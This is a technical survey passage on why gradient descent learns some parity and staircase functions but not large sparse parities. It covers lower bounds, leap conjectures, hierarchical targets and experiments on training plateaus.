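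If the batch size b times the precision ρ is below 1/8, some network can therefore imitate any learner that uses individual examples. If b·ρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithmic factor, gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. With 8 bits of precision (ρ = 1/256), imitation is possible for batches of fewer than 32 examples, and the limit to statistical queries applies to batches larger than roughly 65,000 times the constant and logarithmic factor. Abbe and colleagues leave the range in between open. The limit also does not apply to full-batch training on m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m), because imitation is possible there too.

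It is therefore wrong to say that no architecture trained by gradient descent could learn parity. *The subset parity learning problem* makes this claim for every network of polynomial size and every batch size. Its informal proof treats the random variation between batches as noise unrelated to the hidden set. But the hidden set determines every label, so this variation contains information about the set. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already raised this objection to an earlier argument, pointing out that even if the average gradient is almost the same for every parity, the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs. The post's claim is better supported when it is limited to algorithms that use only averaged information.

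In these constructions, the designer builds the algorithm into the network and training only runs it, so they don't suggest that ordinary networks could learn large parities. The network also can't do better than the algorithm it imitates. Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which handles wrong labels but takes subexponential time, still far more than polynomial. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that every method for learning sparse parities with wrong labels needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

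No lower bound yet covered ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without artificial noise, on ordinary networks. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved one for Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss. One of their targets is a rapid sine wave along a hidden direction, which alternates much as parity does when the sum of its bits increases. They showed that a two-layer network with Gaussian initial weights in its first layer makes essentially no progress on this target for at least exp(n^(1/3)) steps if the learning rate is at most 1/n. While the gradient signal is weak, the first-layer weights behave almost like a random walk, which has no tendency to align with the hidden direction.

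Barzilai and Shamir also study a target that is a product of p smooth functions, each depending on its own hidden direction. They found that training needs about n^(p−1) steps, the same exponent as for sparse parity, provided that rare examples don't dominate the gradients. They do not prove this for parity on ±1 inputs, but their results make it much less likely that sampling noise helps ordinary networks.

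### A parity with no alternatives

The statistical-query argument relies on there being many candidate functions, so it doesn't apply when there is only one. For example, the only parity that uses all n bits is their product, known as the full parity. A statistical-query learner could output it without making any queries, yet networks with standard initial weights fail to learn it once n is even moderately large.

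Shoshani and Shamir proved a lower bound for learning any single parity when the number of relevant bits, k, is large enough. It covers two-layer ReLU networks that start from Gaussian weights and train on the correlation loss, using exact population gradients and adding Gaussian noise to the weights at each step. With high probability, the average of y·f(x) after training is smaller than e^(−k/18), whereas it would be 1 for a network that computed the parity. The theorem requires k to exceed 72 times a logarithm that depends on the width, the input length, the noise and the number of steps. For 2,000 input bits, 100 hidden units, noise of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, k must be at least about 1,330, so the theorem doesn't apply to the small parities that networks learn in experiments.

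The proof builds on a bound by Shoshani and Shamir, who showed that a unit's squared Fourier coefficients, averaged over Gaussian weights, shrink exponentially with k. To derive this bound, they take two independent inputs, x and x′. The probability that a random unit is on for both depends only on the angle between them, so they expand it in powers of x·x′/n. A power below k can't contain all k relevant bits, so it is uncorrelated with the product of the two labels and drops out. The remaining terms are exponentially small in k.

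That bound holds only on average, and some weights have large gradients. If a unit's weights are 1 on the relevant bits and 0 elsewhere, the gradient shrinks only polynomially with k. The proof therefore has to show that training doesn't reach such weights. It compares training with a random walk driven only by the added noise. The random walk is equally likely to go in any direction, so it almost never enters the small region where gradients are large, and outside that region the two processes are nearly indistinguishable. Each step adds noise as large as the initial weights, far more than in ordinary training. But the learning rate may exceed the noise by an exponentially large factor, so the noise isn't simply hiding a usable gradient.

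Shoshani and Shamir also proved a version for the squared loss, but only for a network with a single unit. They left open whether a similar result holds for wider networks with the squared loss, or for stochastic gradient descent.

The positive result in *Learning High-Degree Parities* seems at first to contradict this. It applies to initial weights of ±1 and covers the full parity and parities that leave out only a constant number of bits. With these weights, a unit's weighted sum is n minus twice the number of bits whose sign disagrees with their weight. The full parity is the product of all the bits, which equals the product of all the weights with one change of sign for each disagreement. So the sum already determines the full parity, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit.

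The first layer then doesn't need to learn anything. In the proof, only the output weights train, and a single exact gradient step makes each one proportional to the average of the label times the unit's output. This average is about 1/√n in size. With a number of units proportional to n⁴, the parts of their outputs unrelated to the label average out, and every prediction is correct. If the ReLU is capped at 5, a number proportional to n² is enough.

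With Gaussian weights, each disagreement changes the sum by a different amount, so the sum no longer determines how many there are. The same paper shows that, with such weights, accuracy stays exponentially close to 50% on every parity of at least half the bits. This agrees with Shoshani and Shamir's theorem, which averages over weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. The positive result is also compatible with the theorem because it relies on initial weights of equal size, which such vectors almost never have.

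This exception requires weights close to ±1. The proof for the full parity still holds under Gaussian perturbations of size up to a multiple of 1/n, but perturbations above some constant size prevent learning. In 2024 experiments with 50 input bits, a deeper network with all layers trained still learned something when the perturbation was 0.1 or 0.2, but the same perturbations prevented learning on longer inputs. Learning also failed when a fraction of the weights were set to zero or when the weights were chosen from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Even exact ±1 weights don't help with parities of about half the bits, because there are exponentially many sets of that size and a majority vote's coefficient on each is exponentially small.

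### A missing path or a flat one

In *The subset parity learning problem* (January 2025), Dmitry Vaintrob attributes the failure to a lack of simpler partial solutions that each lower the loss. His hidden sets typically contain about half the bits. For n = 100, the set size k is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

But functions that omit a relevant bit are useless for every k, even when gradient descent can learn the parity. It can learn a parity of three bits out of 50, and a network with ±1 weights learns the full parity in one step. So the lack of such partial solutions can't by itself explain why large parities are unlearnable.

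Another kind of partial solution depends weakly on all the relevant bits instead of strongly on some of them. Take a weighted vote of 51 bits, three of which are relevant, and predict the opposite of the result. The 48 irrelevant bits have weight 1. As the weight on the relevant bits increases, the prediction improves as follows, with ties counted as half right:

| weight on each relevant bit | accuracy | hinge loss |
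|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| 2 | 50.8% | 0.984 |
| 4 | 54.8% | 0.905 |
| very large | 75% | 0.5 |

There is thus a path along which the loss falls all the way, although it is almost flat at the start. The proofs for small k rely on the same kind of weak dependence. The weights make partial progress, but at first the loss falls too little to notice.

For large k, a descending path may be missing or merely too flat to follow. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, using tree tensor networks. These models combine their inputs in a tree, where each node computes a function that is linear in each of its inputs separately, and they can represent the full parity. Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target the model can represent, every imperfect setting of the weights has a path to a lower loss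 along which the loss never increases.

For the full parity, however, they found a point where the loss is very flat. Close to this point, moving a distance r lowers the squared loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For n = 64 and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻³³ times the constant. The tree has n/2 nodes that read the input bits, and all of them must change before the output can follow the parity, so any reduction in loss is a product of at least n/2 small changes. At this point the model gives the same output for every input, so it is closer to a network that has learned nothing, although Furman and colleagues describe the point as a "halfway learned" solution. Tree tensor networks are quite different from ReLU networks, but they are a clear case in which parity is hard even though a descending path always exists.

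Vaintrob's post opens with a comparison that fits this better than his argument about missing paths. A treasure hunter has a device that says "warmer" or "colder", but it answers at random except with a minuscule probability. The device does contain information about the treasure, but far too little to use. How well his conclusion holds depends on k:

| relevant bits | gradient descent with noisy, averaged gradients | partial progress |
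|---|---|---|
| k fixed | can succeed in polynomially many steps | the weights improve steadily or in one large step, and the loss falls very slightly at first |
| k and n − k both grow with n | fails on a typical hidden set, whatever the initial weights | any path is too flat to follow |
| all bits, or all but a constant number | succeeds from ±1 weights, fails from Gaussian weights with the correlation loss | depends on the initial weights |

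These categories describe what happens as n grows, and there is no sharp boundary at any particular n.

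## Proofs for targets that can be learned one step at a time

On uniform inputs, a sparse parity gives a network no simpler function to learn first. A few extra terms in the target can change this. Compare these two functions of three bits out of n:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, show that any linear method needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either the sum or the product. Gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn the sum from a number of examples proportional to n, but it cannot learn the product from that few.

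The sum can take more than two values, so the proofs use squared error. Its three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of 3. Learning x₁ reduces the error to 2, and adding x₁x₂ reduces it to 1. Unlike the product, the sum therefore has partial solutions that reduce the error.

### How each term exposes the next

Suppose a hidden unit computes σ(w·x), where σ is a smooth activation function. If its output weight is 1 and the network's output is still close to zero, the unit's weight on bit i grows at a rate equal to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x). The slope σ′ replaces the on/off state of a ReLU. To keep the numbers simple, we ignore the irrelevant bits, start the relevant weights at zero, and choose a σ whose derivatives at zero all equal 1, as for the exponential function.

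For the sum, the three weights grow as follows:

| bit | term that matters | that term times the bit | growth rate | weight early in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 | about 1 | t |
| x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₁ | about w₁ | t²/2 |
| x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂ | about w₁w₂ | t⁴/8 |

The weight w₁ on x₁ grows immediately. The weight w₂ on x₂ can't grow until the unit responds to x₁, because x₁ averages to zero before then. Once w₁ is positive, inputs with x₁ = +1 count for more in the average, and w₂ starts to grow. The weight w₃ on x₃ starts to grow in the same way once the product w₁w₂ is positive. At t = 0.5 the three weights are about 0.5, 0.125 and 0.008. The last weight starts late, but the delay doesn't depend on n.

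Fitting x₁ doesn't interrupt this process, because it removes x₁ from the remaining error but leaves x₁x₂, the term that drives w₂.

For x₁x₂x₃ alone, w₁ grows at a rate of about w₂w₃, w₂ at about w₁w₃, and w₃ at about w₁w₂. If all three start at zero, they stay there. In a real network they start at about 1/√n, so each grows at a rate of about 1/n at first. If they start equal, their common value w obeys dw/dt = w² and becomes large after a time of about √n. The same equation describes three blocks in Barak and colleagues' product network.

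### Staircase functions

The terms of a function are the parities on which it has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) call a function a staircase if every term with at least two bits has a bit whose removal leaves another term of the function. The absolute values of the terms' coefficients must also lie between fixed positive bounds. The sum above is a staircase, because removing x₃ from x₁x₂x₃ leaves the term x₁x₂, and then removing x₂ leaves the term x₁. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is not a staircase, because it has no two-bit term.

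They proved that a deep network can learn any staircase in time polynomial in n and the number of terms, even if some terms contain all n bits. The network has sparse random connections, and each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias. This lets a unit multiply two bits, since x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1.

Training adjusts one unit at a time, layer by layer. A unit connected to x₂ and a constant stays at zero because x₂ is uncorrelated with the target, even though the unit could output x₂. A unit connected to x₁ and a constant learns x₁, which leaves an error of x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A later unit that receives this learned x₁ and the input bit x₂ then learns x₁x₂, and a third unit multiplies the result by x₃.

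The connections and initial weights within each layer follow the same symmetric distribution, so the designer can't hide an algorithm in the network, unlike in the constructions that imitate Gaussian elimination. But the training is artificial, because it perturbs the weights with noise, deletes small weights, and trains only one layer at a time.

In 2021 the same researchers also used ordinary stochastic gradient descent to train a five-layer ReLU network with 40 units per layer on 30 input bits. It learned the ten-term staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀ almost perfectly, and the terms appeared in its output in order of size. With the same settings, it learned nothing when the target was the ten-bit product alone.

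### Merged staircases

The original definition is stricter than it needs to be for two-layer networks. It excludes x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ because neither x₂ nor x₃ is a term by itself, but a unit that has already learned x₂ through x₁x₂ can use it to learn x₃. *The merged-staircase property* therefore requires only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The size of the terms can still jump, as in x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which qualifies because its last term adds no new bits. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fails because x₃x₄ adds two new bits at once.

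Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn a target from a constant times n examples. The constant may depend on the target and the permitted error, but not on n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of relevant bits, fresh uniform examples at every step, first-layer weights that start at about 1/√n, and a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

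The proof compares training with a set of equations that don't contain n. As n grows, the starting values of the relevant weights shrink to zero, and the irrelevant bits together act on each unit like Gaussian noise. A target can be learned from order-n examples exactly when these limiting equations, started with all relevant weights at zero, can bring the error as low as desired.

Necessity follows quickly from this. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, every contribution to the growth of w₂ or w₃ contains a factor of w₂ or w₃. Both weights start at zero, so they stay there, and the limiting network never learns x₁x₂x₃.

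In the proof of sufficiency, the first layer is trained before the output weights. The proof covers every target of the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_P, with any nonzero coefficients, provided the activation function and its first P derivatives are all nonzero at zero. For other merged staircases, the main theorem uses the activation (1 + z)^L, where L is 2 to the power 8P, which gives a polynomial of degree about 16.8 million for three relevant bits. A further argument extends the result to more ordinary smooth activations, subject to a technical condition.

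The word "nearly" is needed because of targets with certain symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged. In the limiting equations every unit therefore keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄, so the network must give the products x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁x₄ and x₂x₄ the same coefficient. Their coefficients in the target are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The best single value is 1/2, which leaves a squared error of 1, down from 4 initially. Such targets are rare in the sense that randomly chosen coefficients break the symmetry with probability 1.

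### The leap and the number of steps

The limiting equations describe training only for a fixed length of time, because the approximation error can grow extremely fast after that. They show that x₁x₂x₃ needs more than order-n examples, but not how many. To answer this, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any of its terms brings in, when the terms are put in the order that makes this number smallest. Merged staircases are the functions with leap 1.

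They conjecture that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with one fresh example per step, needs about n^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size and again excludes rare symmetric targets.

| target | staircase? | merged staircase? | leap | conjectured steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | yes | 1 | n |
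| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ | no | yes | 1 | n |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | no | no | 2 | n |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | no | 2 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃ | no | no | 3 | n² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | no | 4 | n³ |

Adding x₁x₂ to the four-bit product thus reduces the number of steps for n = 100 from about a million to about a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table also shows that a target with leap 2 needs only a logarithmic factor more steps than one with leap 1, which agrees with Glasgow's result for two-bit XOR.

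The exponent comes from a balance between signal and noise. For a product of k bits, with k at least 3, the relevant weights start at 1/√n and grow according to dw/dt = w^(k−1), so they take a total training time of about n^(k/2−1) to become large. If training takes T steps of size η, ηT must reach that value. The random errors in single-example gradients build up to about η√T, which must not exceed the starting weights of 1/√n. These two conditions give T ≈ n^(k−1) and η ≈ n^(−k/2). With three relevant bits out of 100, this means about 10,000 steps of size 0.001.

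Abbe and colleagues turned this estimate into a proof for Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates follow a normal distribution instead of being ±1. The targets are nested products in which every term brings in at least two new coordinates, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. A two-layer network with a smooth activation learns them in about n^(leap−1) steps, but the training differs from ordinary practice in several ways:

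- The first layer trains before the output layer, and the biases never change.
- The initial output weights are so small that the hidden units don't affect each other.
- After each step, the procedure caps the large first-layer weights and rescales the small ones.

The capping and rescaling treat each weight separately, so the proof assumes that the relevant directions are individual input coordinates, though the learner isn't told which ones. Ordinary gradient descent on Gaussian data would work equally well if someone rotated the inputs, but this procedure would not.

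For a single product, the proof also shows that the useful change comes late. If the first layer stops training earlier by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor, every weight is still close to its starting value. In a network with few enough units, no choice of output weights then gives a noticeably lower error than always outputting 0. So the relevant weights grow throughout, but for most of the run their growth is smaller than their starting values.

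A lower bound also supports the conjecture. It applies to methods that measure only noisy correlations between the label and functions of the input, a restricted form of statistical query. For ±1 bits, these methods need on the order of n^leap computation, which matches the conjectured total for gradient descent when the leap is at least 2. For Gaussian inputs, the proven exponent is only half the leap. The bound doesn't directly cover training on one example at a time, because the proof relies on noise in the averages.

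The leap also doesn't measure how hard a function is for every algorithm. A 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka learns polynomials of a few hidden directions in Gaussian data from a number of examples roughly proportional to n, whatever their leap. Even for gradient descent, reusing examples might reduce the number needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that it would then grow roughly as n to the power max(leap/2, 1).

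The leap is a reliable measure of difficulty only when the number of relevant bits, P, is small, because it counts the bits that a network must discover at once but not the difficulty of combining them. For example, adding the product of half of the bits to x₁ + 2x₂ + … + P·x_P gives a target with leap 1, because the single-bit terms already introduce every bit. But if P is large, the network must still learn a large parity on the bits it has found, which may be as hard as the parities that gradient descent fails to learn.

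### From one saddle point to the next

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. A network that has fitted all the terms on the bits found so far is near such a point. The remaining terms contribute almost nothing to the gradient until the weights on their new bits have grown. The loss therefore plateaus, drops when the network fits the next term, and plateaus again.

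In a 2023 simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 300 sigmoid units on 100 input bits, with both layers learning at once and a constant step size. The target was

x₁ + x₁x₂…x₅ + x₁x₂…x₉ + x₁x₂…x₁₄,

whose terms bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The loss fell in four stages, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. The conjecture predicts the same exponents. In five-layer ReLU networks, the first layer also picked up the relevant bits in groups. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂…x₆, the plateaus became more pronounced as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 400. Cornacchia and colleagues' 2025 experiments on the same target found similar plateaus on uniform inputs.

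These simulations go further than the proof. With a constant step size chosen for the largest leap L, the proof guarantees only that a smaller leap l takes about n^((l+L)/2−1) steps. It guarantees the faster rate of n^(l−1) if the leaps increase in size and the step size is adjusted for each one. Ordinary training seems to achieve the faster rate without this adjustment, and Abbe and colleagues suggest that explaining this would require analyzing both layers as they train together. They also leave open whether the same sequence of plateaus occurs when a large leap comes before a small one.

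The same ordering appears in a simpler problem without products of bits. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the target is the sum of two ReLU units on Gaussian inputs. A single ReLU unit has leap 1, but the sum has leap 2. The direction halfway between the two units' weight vectors produces a signal visible at the start, while the direction that separates them produces a weaker, quadratic signal. The network therefore finds the common direction first and then splits it.

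### Parity on this scale

A parity of k bits on uniform inputs has a single term, so its leap is k, the largest possible for a function of k bits. The conjecture then gives about n^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2, which matches the number of examples in Kou and colleagues' theorem.

On inputs with a constant bias, the same parity has leap 1, because its expansion includes single-bit terms. *The staircase property* already notes this for parities of log n bits with mean 1/2, whose expansions have only polynomially many terms. Extending its theorem to biased bits would show that a network with no hand-built module can learn these parities, while kernel methods of polynomial size cannot. The paper says the extension should hold but does not prove it.

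Equal biases also make the relevant bits interchangeable, so their weights in each unit stay equal in the limiting equations. This symmetry is harmless here because the parity depends only on the sum of its bits.

Daniely and Malach's inputs fall outside the formal definition because their relevant bits are not independent, but they have the same useful property that every relevant bit correlates with the label. From this point of view, their input distribution makes parity learnable by adding first steps that the uniform version lacks, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn parity without such steps.

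### When later layers improve earlier ones

A shallow network can find the right bits and still be slow to combine them. In one of the 2023 simulations, on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with 1,000 units soon put its weight on the right coordinates but then had trouble fitting the terms. A five-layer network reached a better fit faster, although two layers can easily represent the function.

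The theory of deeper networks has to deal with a further problem, because a lower layer that learns before the layers above it may adjust to parts of the target that only they can represent. Suppose the target is a simple function plus α times a more complex one, where α is small. If the complex part correlates with functions that the lower layer can compute, the lower layer's best fit is slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on α. Training the upper layers with the lower layer held fixed might then magnify this error.

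*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) showed how training all the layers together can repair the mistake. As the upper layers learn the complex part, it disappears from the remaining error. The gradient then moves the lower layer closer to the simple function, which gives the upper layers more accurate inputs.

Their targets are sums of the units in another network with quadratic activations, so each layer can double the target's polynomial degree. The depth is at most about log log n, which limits the degree to about log n. They proved that a deep network with quadratic activations can learn these targets efficiently when all its layers train together, while kernel methods and shallower networks cannot.

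The theorem assumes that each level of the target contributes much less than the level below it, a condition called an information gap. This gap keeps the corrections to lower layers small. The condition appears to be important because, in the paper's experiments, deep networks failed to learn hierarchically without it, even when a target network of the same kind generated all the labels.

This proof comes closer to end-to-end training than any other for deep hierarchies, but it doesn't cover ordinary training of standard networks. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as highly specialized.

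Staircases on uniform bits avoid the problem because their terms are uncorrelated. The best coefficient for x₁ is the same whether or not the network has learned x₁x₂, so a lower layer has nothing to correct later. This makes the analysis easier, but staircase proofs therefore don't cover one of the main interactions between layers.

Upper layers might also make lower-level features detectable in the first place, besides removing small errors. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect. If the label is y = x₁x₂, the average of y·x₂ is zero, so a search for single bits that correlate with the label would miss x₂. But if a later layer's response already depends on x₁, the gradient that reaches the lower layer contains that response as a factor. The average of y·x₁·x₂ is 1, so x₂ can then be detected. In the paper's Gaussian model, some hidden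 directions give a signal in the statistic that a purely layer-by-layer method uses only after an upper layer has learned from a visible direction.

The theorem on joint training covers two adjacent sets of weights for a short time, starting from very small values, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The full algorithm calculates the leading directions at each layer instead of using gradient descent. On a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 image data set, adding the backward pass improved accuracy over the forward-only method at the same width.

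### Targets that require more layers

A staircase that adds one bit at a time makes limited use of depth. With products of earlier products, the number of bits in a term can double at every layer. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, define a hierarchical staircase as a function in which one can build every term by multiplying at most D single bits or smaller terms, where D is a constant. For eight inputs, one example combines

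- the pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈;
- the products of four, x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈;
- the product of all eight bits.

The coefficients give each of the three levels the same share of the variance. With n inputs, there are log₂ n levels. The leap is 2 for every n, but the target depends on all the bits, so the leap conjecture doesn't apply.

The learner has one more layer than there are levels. Each layer receives the raw bits and the previous layer's outputs, forms every product of up to D of them, and gives each product one trainable weight. Training goes through the layers in order and fits one weight at a time to the label. It sets small weights to zero and passes on only the products that remain. If two products equal the same term, the first one trained fits the whole term and leaves nothing for the second to fit, so training removes the duplicate.

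This keeps the search small. With 1,024 inputs, there are about 2.1 million products to search at each layer, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ possible parities. Ren, Wang and Lee proved that the procedure learns any hierarchical staircase with a size, running time and number of examples polynomial in n, the number of layers, the number of terms and the inverse of the smallest coefficient. But the polynomial is large. For the 1,024-bit version of the example, the stated formula gives more than 10³⁴ examples per layer, ignoring constants.

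They also proved that a network with a constant number of layers cannot approximate these targets if its activation functions are smooth enough and its weight matrices have small norms. Such a network can be approximated by a polynomial of degree much lower than √n. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √n or more bits, so the network must miss those products.

The restriction on the weights is essential. A two-layer ReLU network can represent each product exactly with a zigzag, using as many units as the product has bits. The products at each level of the example contain n bits in total, so about n·log₂ n units are enough for the whole function, or 10,240 for 1,024 inputs. In this construction, however, the product of all n bits needs a weight matrix with a norm of about n, far above the theorem's limit. The result therefore separates deep networks from shallow ones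 with smooth activations and small weights, not from every shallow network of reasonable size.

Ren, Wang and Lee don't cover end-to-end training, which they leave to future work along with more standard architectures. They do show that the learner can be converted after training into a conventional network with two extra layers.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues study a different kind of hierarchy, the random hierarchy model, which resembles a simple grammar. The model replaces the label with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from m possibilities. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and after L rounds the input has s^L symbols. No string can come from two different symbols, so the input determines the label. The training data include only inputs and labels, not the intermediate symbols.

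Their convolutional network has L layers, each of which applies the same weights to every group of s symbols. This design matches the structure of the grammar, so the designer must know s and the grouping. Training starts at the layer next to the input. Each layer learns by regression to predict the label directly from the first group at its level, without using the layers above it. Fixed random features between the layers supply the nonlinearity.

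This works because strings that come from the same symbol imply the same probabilities for the label, so a layer trained to predict the label gives them nearly the same output. The next layer can then use that output in place of the hidden symbol. At the bottom level, the differences between the label probabilities for different symbols are of order m^(−L/2), and estimating them takes about m^L examples.

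The theorem guarantees learning from roughly that number of examples, provided that strings from different symbols lead to sufficiently different label probabilities. Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that this condition usually holds for randomly chosen rules in one range of m, s and L. The researchers who introduced these models in 2024 conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, that would be 65,536 instead of 64. The new theorem proves only the half of the conjecture about deep networks, and again only for layer-by-layer training, not end-to-end training.

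A hierarchy is not enough for this kind of learning. Ren, Dandi and colleagues also require the label to correlate with the lower-level parts of the target. A parity of eight bits has a hierarchy, since one can multiply the bits in pairs, then multiply the pairs, and then multiply the two results. But on uniform inputs the label is uncorrelated with every pair and every product of four, so a layer cannot learn to predict the label from any one of these parts. The eight-input hierarchical staircase contains the same product of eight bits, but it is learnable because it also includes the pairs and the products of four as separate terms.

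## Experiments on uniform parity: the plateau and the progress inside it

The proofs for uniform inputs rely on very large batches, special initial weights or modified networks. In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks can learn small sparse parities without any of these. They trained the networks on fresh random examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorize.

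### A wide range of settings

The main experiments used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. Barak and colleagues tested fifteen network designs:

- two-layer ReLU networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units;
- two-layer networks of the same widths whose units output zᵏ instead of ReLU(z);
- eight designs using a single unit with a zigzag, polynomial or sine-wave response, which can compute a parity by itself;
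- a network that multiplies k weighted sums of the input.

They combined each design with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three losses (hinge, squared and logistic) and three distributions of initial weights (uniform, Gaussian and random signs). They ran each combination 25 times at each of four learning rates between 0.001 and 1. Every combination met their criterion for success, which was that at least 20% of the runs at some learning rate reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps.

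This criterion is lenient, since it allows 80% of the runs to fail even at the best learning rate. With large enough batches, though, nearly all runs succeeded. Training with small batches is less reliable. cybertronai's *Experiment 1*, an informal replication with 3 relevant bits out of 20, worked only after switching from single examples to batches of 32 and lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1. The 10-bit problems are also a weak test of generalization, because they have only 1,024 possible inputs and training can repeat all of them many times.

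Networks with only k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the parity, were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Transformers, the architecture used in language models, were also less reliable. They also needed batches of at least 16, as well as the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight.

On these small problems, training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The constants differed between designs.

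### Is it random search?

Accuracy stays near 50% for most of a typical run, which might suggest that gradient descent wanders at random until it happens to find the answer. Barak and colleagues call this idea "stumbling in the dark".

Success within 100,000 steps doesn't rule out random search. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, so a program that guessed one set at random per step, and could recognize the right one, would succeed within 100,000 steps about 97% of the time.

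How training time depends on k is better evidence against a random search through weight settings. The probability that random initial weights are close to a correct solution shrinks exponentially with n, so such a search should take exponentially long even when k is small. Instead, the networks learned faster when k was smaller, although nothing in their design or initial weights favored small sets. This is not evidence against a search through sets of k bits, which would also take about nᵏ steps.

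The distribution of training times is evidence against both kinds of search. A search without memory is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one. With 3 relevant bits out of 50, about 51 of a million such searches would pick the right bits on the first try. Barak and colleagues did a million training runs, and none succeeded much earlier than the median.

They also repeated training from the same initial weights with different random examples, and the training times were similar. Different initial weights gave quite different times. This suggests that success didn't depend on lucky random steps, since changing the examples should then have mattered more. The product network analyzed earlier suggests why the initial weights matter. For three relevant bits, its relevant weights become large no later than time one over the cube root of the product of their starting values,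 so smaller starting values can mean a longer wait.

This test used batches of 128 independent examples. The order of the data matters much more when successive inputs are related. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, a four-layer ReLU network trained on one example at a time learned a parity of 5 bits out of 50 from inputs that formed a random walk.

The networks might also be imitating Gaussian elimination, which fails when some labels are wrong. To test this, Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units still learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50 when 49% of the labels were wrong. At that noise level, each correlation with the label shrinks to 2% of its original size, so detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many examples. A method that averages over examples can tolerate this noise if it trains for long enough.

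### What grows during the plateau

Barak and colleagues then looked at the weights in a single sine unit and in a ReLU network with 10 hidden units. In both, the relevant weights grew gradually while the loss stayed flat. The loss began to fall visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

They also plotted a single measure of progress next to the loss: the largest change in any first-layer weight since the start of training. If the weights don't move far, each one takes roughly a random walk, and the relevant ones also drift steadily. After t steps, the drift has moved a relevant weight by an amount proportional to t, while the random steps have typically moved it by an amount proportional to √t. Suppose the drift per step is 1% of the size of a random step. Measured in random steps, the drift contributes 1 after 100 steps and the random walk contributes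 about 10. After 10,000 steps each contributes about 100, and after a million steps the drift contributes 10,000 and the random walk about 1,000.

The largest weight change also grows when there is nothing to learn, so its growth alone is weak evidence of learning. Barak and colleagues compared its curve in parity training with its curve in training on pure noise, and the two were clearly different even while the parity loss was not improving.

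This measurement shows that training has memory, but it doesn't show how training finds the relevant bits. As they point out, even a program that checks every possible set of bits in a fixed order has a progress measure, which is the number of sets it has checked so far.

The Fourier gap is closer to the mechanism in the proofs, because it measures how much more strongly the gradient pushes the relevant weights than the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues computed it exactly by averaging over all 2ⁿ inputs, which is feasible only for small n. They used a relaxed version that compares the largest relevant entry of the gradient with the largest irrelevant one, so a positive gap guarantees only that the gradient identifies at least one relevant bit. For ReLU units with 15 inputs and uniform or Gaussian initial weights, the gap was often comparable to that of a majority vote, the case covered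 by the proof.

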